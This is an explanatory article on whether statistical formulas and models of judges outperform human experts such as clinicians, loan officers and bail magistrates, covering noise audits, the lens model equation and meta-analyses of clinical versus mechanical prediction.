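# Consistency and accuracy in human and algorithmic decisions: do models avoid gross errors but fall short of the best human judgements?

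## How human judges and models are compared

Doctors, loan officers, bail judges and admissions committees all make predictions: whether a tumour will spread, whether a borrower will repay, whether a defendant will come back to court. Researchers in this field call anyone who makes such a prediction a "judge". A simple formula can make many of the same predictions from the same information, and for almost a century researchers have given people and formulas the same cases and checked which came closer to the actual outcome. Unlike a person, a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts. One long-standing view concludes from this that formulas avoid large mistakes, while people, though worse on average, sometimes reach judgements that no formula could match.

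A well-known comparison, Lewis Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), used the records of 861 psychiatric patients from seven American hospitals and clinics, all clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Each patient had taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a questionnaire that yields a profile of scores. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. A formula added three of the scores in each profile, subtracted two others, and treated a high total as a sign of psychosis.

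The scores are the *cues*, the recorded facts from which someone predicts. The diagnosis is the *outcome* (older papers say "criterion"), against which the prediction is checked. *Validity* is the correlation between predictions and outcomes over many cases. It is 1 if they line up perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The average clinician had a validity of 0.28 and the formula 0.44. Even the best possible weighted sum of 11 scores, with weights fitted to these same patients, reached only 0.46, so neither the clinicians nor the formula predicted the diagnoses well.

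The outcome was itself a diagnosis, so the clinicians and the formula were predicting other professionals' verdicts, and the sample left out patients whose diagnosis was unclear. Validity here is a correlation, which depends only on whether high ratings go with psychosis, so a clinician who rates every patient two steps too high has the same validity as one who does not. One correlation over 861 patients also does not give the size of the worst miss or the number of exact hits, so it cannot settle whether people are worse on average but sometimes brilliant.

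### Collecting information and combining it

Clinical prediction has two steps. A person gathers the facts, by interviewing the patient or looking at a slide, and then a person or a model combines them into one prediction. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, describes a study by Einhorn in which expert doctors noticed the right features but combined them badly. The doctors coded the features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, and then rated each patient's overall severity. All the patients later died, and the overall ratings had virtually no correlation with how long they had lived. But a statistical model that combined the features the doctors had coded did predict survival.

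The debate over "clinical" and "statistical" prediction is about how to combine information into a prediction. Paul Meehl, the psychologist whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* started the debate, therefore held that a fair comparison gives both sides the same information. Otherwise, a difference in accuracy might come from the information itself rather than from how it was combined.

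Human judges and formulas are not always compared on the same information. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) included a study if both sides had the same information or if one side had everything the other had and more. In most of its 136 studies the person had the extra information, and in none did the formula. Sarbin's 1943 study of college grades is typical. His equation used an aptitude score and the high-school record. The counsellors had both of those, along with interest and personality tests, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview, and they predicted no better than the equation. Extra information therefore can't explain why a formula did better in any of these studies, but it might be the only reason a person did.

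Grove and Meehl also required clinicians and formulas to predict the same cases. They excluded comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict the difficult patients while the formula had to predict everyone. The earliest comparison they knew of, a 1928 study of Illinois parolees by the sociologist Burgess, partly shares this flaw. The prison psychiatrists gave no definite prediction for a sizeable share of the men, whereas a simple tally of 21 background factors gave a prediction for every one.

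Comparing doctors and models under the same-information rule shows which combines the information better. On the job, a doctor may also have *private information*, meaning facts about the case that the model lacks, so the comparison does not settle which would do better there. A hospital choosing between them cares about both questions.

### Bias, noise and what nobody could predict

*Bias* is average error in one direction, and *noise* is unwanted variation between judgements of the same case, whether by one person at different times or by different people. Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), in the article *Noise*, illustrate the difference with a bathroom scale. A scale that always reads four pounds too low is biased but not noisy, while one that gives two different readings when the same person steps on it twice is noisy. Kahneman later wrote a book, also called *Noise* (2021),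 with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024) states their error equation: mean squared error equals bias squared plus noise squared, where noise is measured as a standard deviation.

That version leaves out the uncertainty in the outcome itself. Take all the patients who share the same recorded facts. Call the outcome *Y* and its average among them *μ*; call the prediction *P* and its average, over judges and occasions, *m*. Any single error then splits into three pieces:

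*P* − *Y* = (*m* − *μ*) + (*P* − *m*) − (*Y* − *μ*)

Square this and average it. The cross terms drop out, because the second and third pieces each average zero and, so long as the judge's fluctuations have nothing to do with the patient's fate, do not move together. What remains is:

mean squared error = bias² + noise variance + the variance nobody could predict

Suppose that patients with a given chart stay in hospital for 10 days on average, with a standard deviation of 3 days. A doctor's predictions for such a chart average 11 days, with a standard deviation of 4. Her mean squared error is 26, the sum of her squared bias (1), the variance of her predictions (16) and the variance of the patients' stays (9). A crude formula that always predicts 12 days has twice her bias but no variance, so its mean squared error is 4 + 0 + 9 = 13. The best possible prediction from the chart alone, 10 days,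 would still have a mean squared error of 9.

The condition about fluctuations matters a good deal. If the doctor raises her estimate because a patient looks grey in a way that no chart records, her variation correlates with the outcome, and part of the equation's noise term reflects knowledge. Much of the disagreement between defenders of formulas and defenders of human insight is about how often this happens.

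Chance affects models too. Kane and Broomell (2020), in *Applications of the bias-variance decomposition to human forecasting*, note that statisticians now treat a fitted model as a random result because it depends on the noisy data used to fit it. If the hospital formula were fitted to another year's patients, its prediction for this chart might be 9 days instead of 12. Once the hospital fixes the formula, this sampling error becomes a steady error, repeated for every patient with the same chart. Steady errors can also cancel in an average. A formula that is 2 days too high for old patients and 2 days too low for an equal number of young ones has no bias overall, but it adds 4 to each patient's squared error.

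The last term can be large. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) interviewed 40 families from a decades-long study to find out why predictions about people's lives so often fail. In *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, they note that these predictions can be surprisingly inaccurate whether experts or algorithms make them. Better cues can shrink this term, but a better way of combining the same cues cannot.

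### Kinds of noise, and how to measure it

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use *system noise* to mean the variation in judgements across an organisation, and they divide it into two parts. *Level noise* is the variation in how harsh or lenient judges are in general, and *pattern noise* is the variation in how judges respond to particular cases. The two are related to system noise by the formula system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise². Bail decisions show both kinds, according to *When noise influences decision making* (2021), an excerpt from their book published by Marketplace. Some bail judges are far more lenient than others, and judges also disagree about which defendants are dangerous. The excerpt also gives an example of level noise in American asylum decisions, where cases were assigned at random and one judge admitted 5% of applicants while another admitted 88%.

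Pattern noise includes *occasion noise*, the variation in one person's judgements from one day to the next. Kahneman and colleagues report that when software developers estimated the time for the same task on two separate days, their estimates differed by 71% on average. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein argue that pattern noise is the largest source of noise in many systems, according to *Should Humans Be More Like Machines?*, Kling's review of their book. Whether a difference counts as bias or noise depends on whose errors one averages. For example, a strict bail judge's severity is bias if one averages only that judge's errors, but noise if one averages the errors of the whole court.

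To measure noise, an organisation can run a *noise audit*, in which several professionals independently judge the same cases. In the book's main example, underwriters at an insurance company priced identical policies and claims adjusters valued identical claims. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports a median difference of 55% for the underwriters and 43% for the adjusters. When Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein asked 828 executives from various industries how much variation they would expect in expert judgements, the median answer was 10%.

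The earlier article by Kahneman and colleagues shows how to calculate disagreement in audits of this type, using two financial firms with about 70 and 50 participants. If one employee values a case at $600 and another at $1,000, they differ by $400, which is 50% of their $800 average. Averaged over all pairs and cases, the figure was 48% at one firm and 60% at the other. Executives had expected 5% to 10%. Experienced employees disagreed about as much, with figures of 46% and 62% among those with five or more years in the job.

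An audit can measure how much judges disagree without any data on outcomes, but it cannot show whose judgement is most accurate. Two underwriters whose prices differ by 55% cannot both be right, but even if they agreed perfectly, the price could be bad. Because everyone in an audit works from the same case file, the disagreement cannot come from one person knowing something a colleague did not, as it can in everyday records.

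### Three kinds of model

"The model" in these debates may be any of three things, which differ in what someone needs in order to build them.

An *outcome-trained model* is a formula or program fitted to the outcomes of past cases. For example, Dawes predicted the ratings that psychology faculty at the University of Oregon had given 111 graduate students some years after admission. He used three cues: the student's score on the Graduate Record Examination (a standard entrance test), undergraduate grades, and the selectivity of the student's college. He fitted the cues' weights to the ratings, and the model had a validity of 0.38 when tested on students not used in the fitting.

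A *model of the judge* is a formula fitted to a person's past judgements, rather than to outcomes, and then used in the person's place. Goldberg built one for each of his 29 clinicians by regressing the clinician's ratings on 11 test scores. The resulting weights describe how the clinician typically used the scores, without the day-to-day variation. Most of these models were more valid than the clinicians they were fitted to. Older papers call the method "bootstrapping", but it is unrelated to the statistical resampling technique of that name.

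To build an *equal-weight rule*, someone picks the cues, decides whether each counts for or against, puts them on a common scale and adds them up, without needing data on past outcomes or judgements. For a loan, Kahneman and colleagues suggest six to eight cues, with assets counting for the applicant and liabilities against. In the Oregon data, the equal-weight rule had a correlation of 0.48 with students' later performance, higher than the fitted weights. The admissions committee's average ratings of the same students had a correlation of 0.19, although Dawes had usable committee ratings for only 23 of the 111.

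### What "the best human judgement" can mean

The claim that the best human judgements beat any model can also mean several things. It may refer to the best single answer on one case. When 29 clinicians rate each patient, one of them will usually be close to the truth, but nobody knows which one until the outcome is known. Kahneman and colleagues observe that when a team's shots at a target all drift to one side, extra scatter can produce a lucky hit.

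The best human judgement may also mean that of the judge with the best long-run record. Goldberg's most accurate clinician had a validity of 0.39 over all 861 patients, well above the average clinician but below the formula's 0.44. In three of the seven clinical settings, the top clinician beat the formula, once by 0.56 to 0.39. But the top clinician was not the same person in every setting, and picking the best of 29 after seeing the results overstates that clinician's accuracy.

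Finally, "the best human judgement" may mean the pooled judgement of many people. Averaging all 29 ratings of each patient gave a validity of 0.35, compared with 0.28 for the typical clinician, because individual fluctuations partly cancel out. Pooling does not require anyone to identify the best expert in advance, but every expert has to judge every case.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

All of these comparisons need outcomes. Goldberg's data included one for every patient, but bail data don't include one for every defendant. According to *Psychological AI*, a bail judge in the United States either releases an arrested defendant on a promise to return or sets a sum of money as bail, which often means jail for people too poor to pay. The court learns whether a defendant who goes free comes back, but nobody learns what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

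Suppose a bail judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and jails 30. A model would jail ten of those the judge released and release ten of those the judge jailed. The court recorded how many of the first ten failed to appear, but it has no such data for the other ten because they were in jail. The natural fix is to assume that they would have behaved like released defendants with the same age, charge and record. That works if the judge had no information beyond the recorded cues. If the judge jailed a man because of something said in the courtroom, he may be riskier than the released defendants he is matched with, and the comparison then makes the model look better than it is.

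D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the selective labels problem, in which the data for judging a new system come from the decisions that the system is supposed to improve. The article comments on statistical methods for such data by Ben-Michael and colleagues, who tried them out on a real criminal justice case. The problem also means that human mistakes can go unrecorded, as when a bail judge jails a harmless defendant. Kahneman and colleagues note that loan officers wait years to find out how approved loans turned out and almost never hear what became of rejected applicants.

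The Oregon figures have the same gap. The faculty rated only admitted students, so the applicants whom the committee liked least are missing from the data. Cutting off the low end of a scale usually lowers its correlation with other measures, and the effect tends to be largest for the scale used to make the cut. The committee was probably a better judge of applicants than its correlation of 0.19 suggests, but the size of the difference cannot be estimated from these data.

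## The case for consistency: a model of the judge beats the judge

A bank that never learns how its rejected applicants would have repaid cannot train a formula on their repayments, but it does have a long record of its loan officers' decisions. In the 1960s, researchers in management and psychology proposed using that kind of record to fit a model of the judge, a formula that predicts the person's decisions. Such a model copies some of the person's mistakes. The argument for using it is that people apply their own policies erratically, and a formula removes that inconsistency.

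### A sensible policy, applied erratically

Bowman (1963), in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, studied how managers decide how much to produce and how many workers to employ. He took the numbers in his decision rules from the managers' own past decisions rather than from a model of the firm's costs. Kunreuther (1969), in *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making*, explains the underlying theory that a manager makes good decisions on average but may vary a great deal around that average. Suppose a manager usually raises output by 60 units when the sales forecast rises by 100, but raises it by 90 after a customer shouts at her about a late delivery and by 30 after her boss grumbles about overtime. If 60 is about right, both departures cost the firm money, and a rule that used 60 would avoid them.

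*Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) reviews comparisons between such rules and the managers whose decisions they were based on. Bowman's rules would have improved on the managers' decisions in three of four cases, from companies making ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint. Kunreuther's two-variable rule would have let an electronics firm hold 25% less stock while serving its customers better. Both results were calculated afterwards, and nobody ran the factories by the rules. Moskowitz (1974) gave 86 managers a simulated production problem, and none of them did better than the model of their own decisions.

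*Testing Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory Using a Competitive Gaming Environment* found that simple decision rules fitted players' choices well in a competitive business game, but that a player's rank was related to both how biased and how erratic their choices were. A rule fitted to a player's choices removes the erratic variation but keeps the bias.

Goldberg made the same argument about clinical psychologists. A clinician "has his days", when boredom, tiredness, illness or distractions lead him to rate the same test profile differently than he would on other occasions. This random error can only lower the validity of his judgements. Goldberg's example is a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who notes each caller's sex, education, past attempts and access to a weapon, but only occasionally learns what happened to a caller. If his predictions have a validity of 0.40, Goldberg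 thought someone could raise it without collecting outcomes, by separating the psychologist's policy from the random error in how he applies it.

He proposed this only for situations without usable outcome data. Where such data exist, he thought people should fit a formula to the data, and experts should look for new cues and better ways to combine them. He also quotes Dudycha and Naylor (1966), who put the position more bluntly. They concluded that people tend to arrive at correct strategies but then fail to use them consistently, so once researchers have the strategy, "the human should be removed from the system and replaced by his own strategy".

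The idea has a forerunner in American farming, where experts in the early twentieth century rated the quality of seed corn in spring to predict the size of the crop. According to Armstrong, Hughes had experts rate 500 ears in 1917 and then built a model of a typical expert. Henry Wallace, later vice-president of the United States, drew on this work in 1923 to argue that people could study jobs that involve thinking as systematically as manual jobs. The experts largely agreed with one another and the model followed their ratings closely, but its predictions correlated only weakly with the actual yield. Hughes did not report how accurate the experts' own ratings were, so his study can't show whether the model beat them. It was still useful to the experts because it showed that they put too much weight on the length of the ear, an error the model reproduced.

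### How to build one

Building a model of a judge takes four steps.

1. Choose the cues and express each as a number. Armstrong advises starting with everything the judge might be using, including things the judge may not notice, such as a job applicant's height or accent, and then cutting the list to a handful.
2. Give the judge a set of cases and record a numerical judgement for each. Armstrong suggests at least 20 invented cases or more than 100 real ones. Real cases are harder because the cues tend to rise and fall together, which makes it difficult to tell which of them the judge is responding to.
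3. Run a regression with the judgements, rather than the outcomes, as the thing to predict. This gives the set of weights whose weighted sum of the cues comes closest to the judge's ratings.
4. For each new case, multiply the cues by the weights, add them up, and use the total in place of the judge's rating.

People can sometimes state their weights directly. Yntema and Torgerson (1961) trained six people for 11 days to judge the "worth" of 180 ellipses that differed in size, shape and colour, telling them the right answer each time. In a final test without feedback, Armstrong reports, the average validity was 0.84 for the people and 0.89 for the models of them. Formulas using the weights the people said they used also reached 0.89. Goldberg found this result especially persuasive because the experimenters had made up the true worth of each ellipse, and it was not a weighted sum of the cues,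 so the models did better than the people despite having the wrong form.

### The lens model equation

There is an exact answer to when a copy of a judge will be more valid than the judge. The psychologist Egon Brunswik described a person as seeing the outcome through a set of cues, as through a lens. Hammond, Hursch and Todd turned this picture into an equation in 1964, and Tucker gave it the form that researchers still use. It needs two regressions on the same cues, one that predicts the outcomes and one that predicts the judge's ratings. Four quantities come out of them:

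- *R*ₑ is the correlation between the outcomes and the best weighted sum of the cues. It measures how predictable the outcome is from these cues.
- *R*ₛ is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum that best reproduces them. Researchers usually call it the judge's consistency.
- *G* is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It measures how closely the judge's policy matches the best one.
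- *C* is the correlation between the leftovers, meaning whatever part of the outcomes the best weighted sum misses and whatever part of the ratings the judge's own weighted sum misses.

The equation is:

judge's validity = *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ + *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

We can see why it holds by scaling the outcomes and the ratings to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their correlation is then the average, over cases, of outcome times rating. Each outcome is a weighted sum of the cues, with standard deviation *R*ₑ, plus a leftover with standard deviation √(1 − *R*ₑ²). Each rating splits the same way, with *R*ₛ in place of *R*ₑ. Multiplying an outcome by a rating gives four products. The two that pair a weighted sum with a leftover average zero, because the leftovers from a regression don't correlate with the cues that went into it. The product of the two weighted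 sums averages *G* · *R*ₑ · *R*ₛ, and the product of the two leftovers averages *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²).

The model of the judge is the judge's weighted sum with the leftover removed. Setting *R*ₛ to 1 in the equation gives:

model's validity = *G* · *R*ₑ

Subtracting the judge's validity from the model's gives:

model's advantage = *G* · *R*ₑ · (1 − *R*ₛ) − *C* · √(1 − *R*ₑ²) · √(1 − *R*ₛ²)

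So the model gains from applying the policy every time, and it loses whatever the judge knew that the weighted sum leaves out. The model is more valid than the judge as long as *C* stays below a break-even value:

break-even *C* = [*G* · *R*ₑ / √(1 − *R*ₑ²)] · √[(1 − *R*ₛ) / (1 + *R*ₛ)]

If the judge's departures from the policy are pure noise, *C* is zero, and a model of any policy with some validity is more accurate than the judge. If *G* is negative, the policy points the wrong way, and applying it consistently makes things worse. Armstrong says, for example, that academic reviewers tend to mark down surprising findings, so a researcher who has one should hope that the reviewers are inconsistent.

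Calling *R*ₛ "consistency" is a little misleading. Suppose a clinician always follows the rule that a high score on one scale is alarming only if another score is low. He is perfectly consistent, but no weighted sum reproduces his ratings exactly, so his *R*ₛ is below 1. It is also below 1 if he reacts to something nobody recorded as a cue. Goldberg cites ten years of research in which simple regressions predicted judges' ratings about as well as the judges' own reliability allowed, which suggests that most of the shortfall is random, with *C* picking up the rest.

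### What Goldberg found

Goldberg chose the task of telling psychotic from neurotic patients by their personality-test profiles. Paul Meehl had picked this task because clinicians believed that the pattern of scores mattered. If they were right, a weighted sum of the scores would be a very poor substitute for reading the whole profile. The 29 clinicians in Goldberg's study shared this belief.

Over all 861 patients, the typical clinician had a validity of 0.28 and the typical model 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 (86%) were more valid than the clinician they were modelled on. The gains were small, at most 0.07, and the other four models were behind by 0.01 or less.

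A regression can fit chance patterns in the cases it was built on, so Goldberg also built each model on some of the patients and compared it with the clinician on the rest. When he built the models on half of the patients, 86% still beat their clinicians. This fell to 79% with a seventh of the patients (123 profiles) and 72% with a tenth (86 profiles), by which point the average gain had fallen from 0.03 to 0.02. At the hospital where the clinicians did best, which had 200 patients, all 29 models beat their clinicians when he used every profile, and 62% did when he fitted the 11 weights to only 33 profiles.

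The lens model equation accounts for the typical result. For the typical clinician, *G* was 0.68, *R*ₑ was 0.46, *R*ₛ was 0.77 and *C* was 0.08. The model's validity is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The clinician's is 0.31 × 0.77, or 0.24, plus 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64, or 0.05, which totals 0.29. The measured value was 0.28, and the two differ because the inputs are rounded averages over 29 people. The model gains 0.07 from perfect consistency and loses 0.05 by lacking the clinician's extra knowledge. The clinician would match the model if *C* were 0.13. The clinicians' departures from their own policies therefore carried real information, but only a bit more than half as much as they needed to match the model.

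In one of the seven settings, with 181 patients, the clinicians' departures from their models were informative enough for the typical clinician to beat the typical model, with a validity of 0.20 against 0.13. In that setting *C* was 0.19, and the clinicians' weights matched the best weights poorly (*G* = 0.24). The typical clinician and the typical model were practically tied in another setting, and the model was ahead in the remaining five.

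The same numbers cast doubt on the claim that people find a sensible policy. The best weighted sum of the 11 scores had a validity of 0.46. Poorly chosen weights lowered the typical clinician's validity from 0.46 to 0.31, and applying them inconsistently lowered it further to 0.28. A model of the judge corrects only the inconsistency, which caused a fifth as much loss as the weights. Armstrong notes that when Dawes and Corrigan reanalysed four sets of data, including Goldberg's, weighting all the cues equally did better than using the judges' weights.

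### Why modelling the average of 29 clinicians did not help

A model fitted to the average of all 29 clinicians' ratings had a validity of 0.33, slightly below the 0.35 of the average itself. The equation shows why modelling improved on individual clinicians but not on their average.

| | Typical clinician | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
| *G* (match with the best weights) | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| *R*ₛ (consistency) | 0.77 | 0.89 |
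| *C* (knowledge in the leftovers) | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Break-even *C* | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Judge's validity | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Model's validity | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Averaging the clinicians' judgements cancels much of their random error, so the average judge is already closer to a formula's consistency and a model has less to gain. Averaging doesn't cancel what the clinicians noticed in common that a weighted sum can't express, and with less noise these shared observations make up a larger share of what the weighted sum leaves unexplained. *C* therefore rises from 0.08 to 0.13 while the break-even value falls. Replacing the average judge with a model gains 0.036 from consistency and loses 0.052 in knowledge.

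Goldberg concluded that pooling may generally improve judgements more than modelling does, but it is expensive. As a compromise, he suggested pooling the clinicians once, fitting a model to their average, and using the model after that. This model scored 0.33, which is still better than a single clinician's 0.28. He thought modelling might still help with a panel of only a few judges, since averaging fewer people cancels less noise, but he could not test this with his data.

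### How general the gain is

Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, combined mathematical analysis with results from many studies and concluded that replacing a judge with a model of that judge will improve judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions. He thought people could therefore use such a model untested when they have no outcomes to check it against. Later evidence has supported his view that the gains are small and that there are some exceptions.

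The largest collection of evidence is Karelaia and Hogarth's *Determinants of linear judgment* (2007), which gathered lens model statistics from 78 papers covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 individual judgements. The average validity was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for the models of them. On average *G* was 0.81, *R*ₑ 0.79, *R*ₛ 0.80 and *C* only 0.05. The average gain was above zero however they divided the tasks, whether by number of cues, type of study or the judges' experience.

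The gain was 0.11 for novices, 0.05 for people with some training and 0.01 for experts. Experts' weights matched the best weights less well than novices' did, but experts' departures from their own weighted sums were much more informative, with a *C* of 0.17 against 0.03. The gain was also smaller when judges had to find or assess the cues (0.05) than when the experimenter gave them the cues as numbers (0.10). This matters in practice because a doctor at a bedside has to work out what the cues are before combining them.

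Three features of these data probably make the models look better than they are. About four-fifths of the tasks were laboratory tasks, and in many of those the experimenters generated the outcomes in a way that made *C* zero, so judges had nothing to learn beyond the weighted sum. Most of the judges were novices. The researchers also measured the models' validity on the same cases they had used to fit them. Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that only a test on fresh cases can show how valid such a model is. In Goldberg's data, the models' validity fell by about 0.01 on fresh cases.

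Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, excluded studies that gave the judges feedback on their accuracy, which doctors and managers rarely get. This left 52 tasks from 35 studies. The average gain was 0.07, and the models were more accurate than the judges in 42 tasks. The gain was again larger for novices (0.12) than for experts (0.03), for whom the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.10. By field, the average gain was 0.14 in psychology, 0.11 in education, 0.02 in business and zero in medicine. The psychology figure owes much to one study with eight student judges, in which two tasks showed gains of 0.73 and 0.67, far larger than any in the other studies.

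The authors prefer a second analysis that corrects for measurement error, using methods from Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann (2013), *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making*. If a test score or a recorded outcome is unreliable, its correlation with anything else comes out too low, and the correction estimates what the correlation would be with a perfect measurement. On the 44 tasks with enough information, the correction raised the average gain from 0.07 to 0.23, and in medicine from 0.01 to 0.35. It also reversed the ranking of experts and novices, so that experts gained more. Because the result depends so much on the method of analysis, it doesn't settle whether experts gain anything. The corrected figures also apply only if measurements are perfect. A hospital that replaced its doctors' judgements with a formula would have to use the measurements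 it has, so the uncorrected gain is the better guide to what would happen there.

The equation also accounts for the cases in which the model does not beat the judge. Kaufmann and Wittmann include a study by Grebstein in which clinicians and students estimated people's IQ from their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The models did worse than the clinicians and students by 0.14 to 0.19. These estimates are rough because the study had only 30 profiles and ten cues, but a loss that size means that the judges were much more accurate because they departed from a weighted sum. Models of professional and student weather forecasters predicted temperature and rainfall just as accurately as the forecasters did.

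In Armstrong's review, which counts studies rather than averaging them, the models did better than the judges in eight comparisons, worse in one and equally well in two. They did worse in a study of the Israeli army, in which 116 interviewers rated 26,197 conscripts on their probability of success. The outcome was whether a conscript later got into disciplinary trouble, for instance by deserting. The interviewers' ratings had a correlation of 0.230 with the outcome, and the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.216. The interviewers gave credit for independence, which probably does not help predict who will stay out of trouble, and Armstrong attributes the result to the models applying this mistake more consistently than the interviewers did.

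Another apparent failure of these models was due to how the data were scaled. Libby (1976) asked bank loan officers to predict which of 60 large corporations would go bankrupt, and found that only 23% of the models beat the officer they were based on. But some of the financial figures were badly skewed, and a few extreme values can dominate a weighted sum. When Goldberg (1976) rescaled the figures, 72% of the models beat their officer. Anyone who builds such a model has to get details like this right, which the loan officers never had to think about.

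Where the gain in accuracy is close to zero, the remaining argument for the model is that it saves time. Armstrong describes a hospital where 12 physicians each read the files of 200 internship applicants, at about eight minutes a file, and then met for two full days to choose. That comes to about 64 working days of physicians' time. With a model of the physicians, a clerk could enter the data in less than a day. Goldberg argued on the same grounds that a judge is worth keeping on the task only if substantially more valid than the model, and he found no such judge among his 29 clinicians.

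### Modelling 21 magistrates in Texas

Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, fitted a model to each of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. In the more serious misdemeanour cases, a magistrate holds a hearing and either releases the defendant on a promise to return (a "personal bond") or sets cash bail. The researchers had 22,361 such decisions from 2020 to 2025. They used small decision trees instead of weighted sums. Each tree predicts the ruling from the answers to a sequence of up to five yes-or-no questions about things like the defendant's age, previous warrants and pending charges.

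For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the tree matched at least 85% of the rulings that remained after the researchers removed those that no good tree could predict. They removed about 18% of all rulings, and up to a third for some magistrates. For one magistrate, the best tree matched 66% of the rulings before the removal, and a tree matched 92% afterwards. If a tree matches 85% of the remaining rulings and none of the removed ones, it matches roughly 70% of all rulings.

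The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of the removed cases and found a reason for the mismatch in every one. Some were clerical errors, such as a form with two incompatible boxes ticked. In others the magistrate knew about charges in another county, or about details that the database has no field for. One defendant had missed a court date because he was in custody somewhere else. Two men faced the same charge of assaulting a family member, and the one whose violence was much worse did not get a personal bond. Manchanda and colleagues treat all of these cases as noise, which is reasonable for describing a magistrate's usual policy. But if the model is meant to replace the magistrate, only the clerical errors are noise. The other mismatches reflect knowledge of the kind that *C* measures, which a model built this way leaves out by design.

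The trees also differed between magistrates. In similar cases matched by the researchers, the same magistrate ruled the same way about 76% of the time, but two different magistrates agreed only about 55% of the time. For defendants aged 24 or younger, the trees for one pair of magistrates gave opposite results in 94% of cases. Some of this disagreement may reflect differences in the cases each magistrate received, since the researchers found that cases were not assigned quite at random.

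Replacing each magistrate with his or her own tree would therefore end the variation from day to day but keep the variation between magistrates, so a young defendant's release would still depend on whose tree the court used. The county could use one tree for everyone or average all 21, but to find out which option predicts best, it would need data on which defendants came back to court and stayed out of trouble. Manchanda and colleagues did not have this data, so they can't say whether any tree is more accurate than its magistrate, and they do not recommend replacing magistrates with trees.

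## The case for simple formulas

A model of a magistrate's decisions is worth building only if the magistrate weighs the facts well. Paul Meehl and Robyn Dawes, the psychologist behind the Oregon admissions study, doubted that experts usually do. They thought experts were good at knowing which facts matter, and in which direction, but poor at combining them. If so, instead of copying its experts' judgements, a court or a bank can ask them for a short list of cues, add the cues up, and expect the total to predict better than the experts do.

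### What experts are good at

Dawes compares experts to chess grandmasters, who consider no more moves than weaker players but know which ones to look at. Combining facts is a different skill, and it is hard even with two of them. Suppose one applicant to graduate school has an entrance-test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Most people would agree that a strength in one measure can make up for a weakness in the other, but they would still have to decide how many test points a difference in grades is worth. Among serious applicants, test scores ran from about 500 to 800 and grades from 3.0 to 4.0. The gap between the two applicants is about a quarter of the range in scores and two-fifths of the range in grades, so a formula that counts both equally relative to their ranges prefers the second applicant. A committee member who has never thought about the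 ranges has to guess, and may guess differently for the next pair.

In Einhorn's 1972 study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors scored nine features of each biopsy and also gave an overall rating. Formulas that used the nine scores outdid the overall ratings at predicting survival. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe the link between the formulas and survival as modest but statistically significant. They also admit that the line between scoring and combining isn't always clear. A doctor's impression of the whole slide could be one more cue for the formula, or it could already be a judgement that combines the other cues.

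Dawes and colleagues also describe a study of parole in Pennsylvania by Carroll and others. The parole board followed its interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases from 1977 and 1978. The interviewers rated each inmate's prospects, and about a quarter of the parolees failed within a year, for instance by absconding or committing a crime. None of the ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with any of these outcomes. A formula using the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules had a correlation of 0.22, which is still poor. The interviewers were better at predicting how serious a new crime would be (0.27), but a single yes-or-no fact, past heroin use, was a better predictor (0.45).

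### The record since 1954

Meehl's 1954 book covered roughly 20 studies that compared clinicians with formulas. According to *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972), the formula did better or tied in every one. In 1965 Meehl knew of only one study in which the clinicians did better, and Goldberg disputed that one. By 1986 Meehl had counted about 90 studies, of which hardly half a dozen leaned towards the clinician.

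*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) gives the full analysis of the 136 studies that Grove and Meehl had summarised earlier. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate than the clinicians. Bishop and Trout report in *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules* that, in the earlier summary, 64 studies clearly favoured the formula, 64 showed about equal accuracy, and 8 clearly favoured the clinician.

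A tie in this count is a study in which neither side was clearly ahead, so the number of ties depends on the researchers' threshold for a clear win. The formulas' 64 clear wins are 47% of the studies. Grove and colleagues report that the share with a substantial win for the formula ranges from 33% to 47%, depending on the analysis. Bishop and Trout count ties in the formula's favour because their rule is that formulas are at least as reliable as experts with the same evidence. A hospital manager could just as fairly conclude that in about half of the studies, replacing the clinicians would have made predictions cheaper but no better. The eight wins for clinicians had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and to the extra information that the clinicians had.

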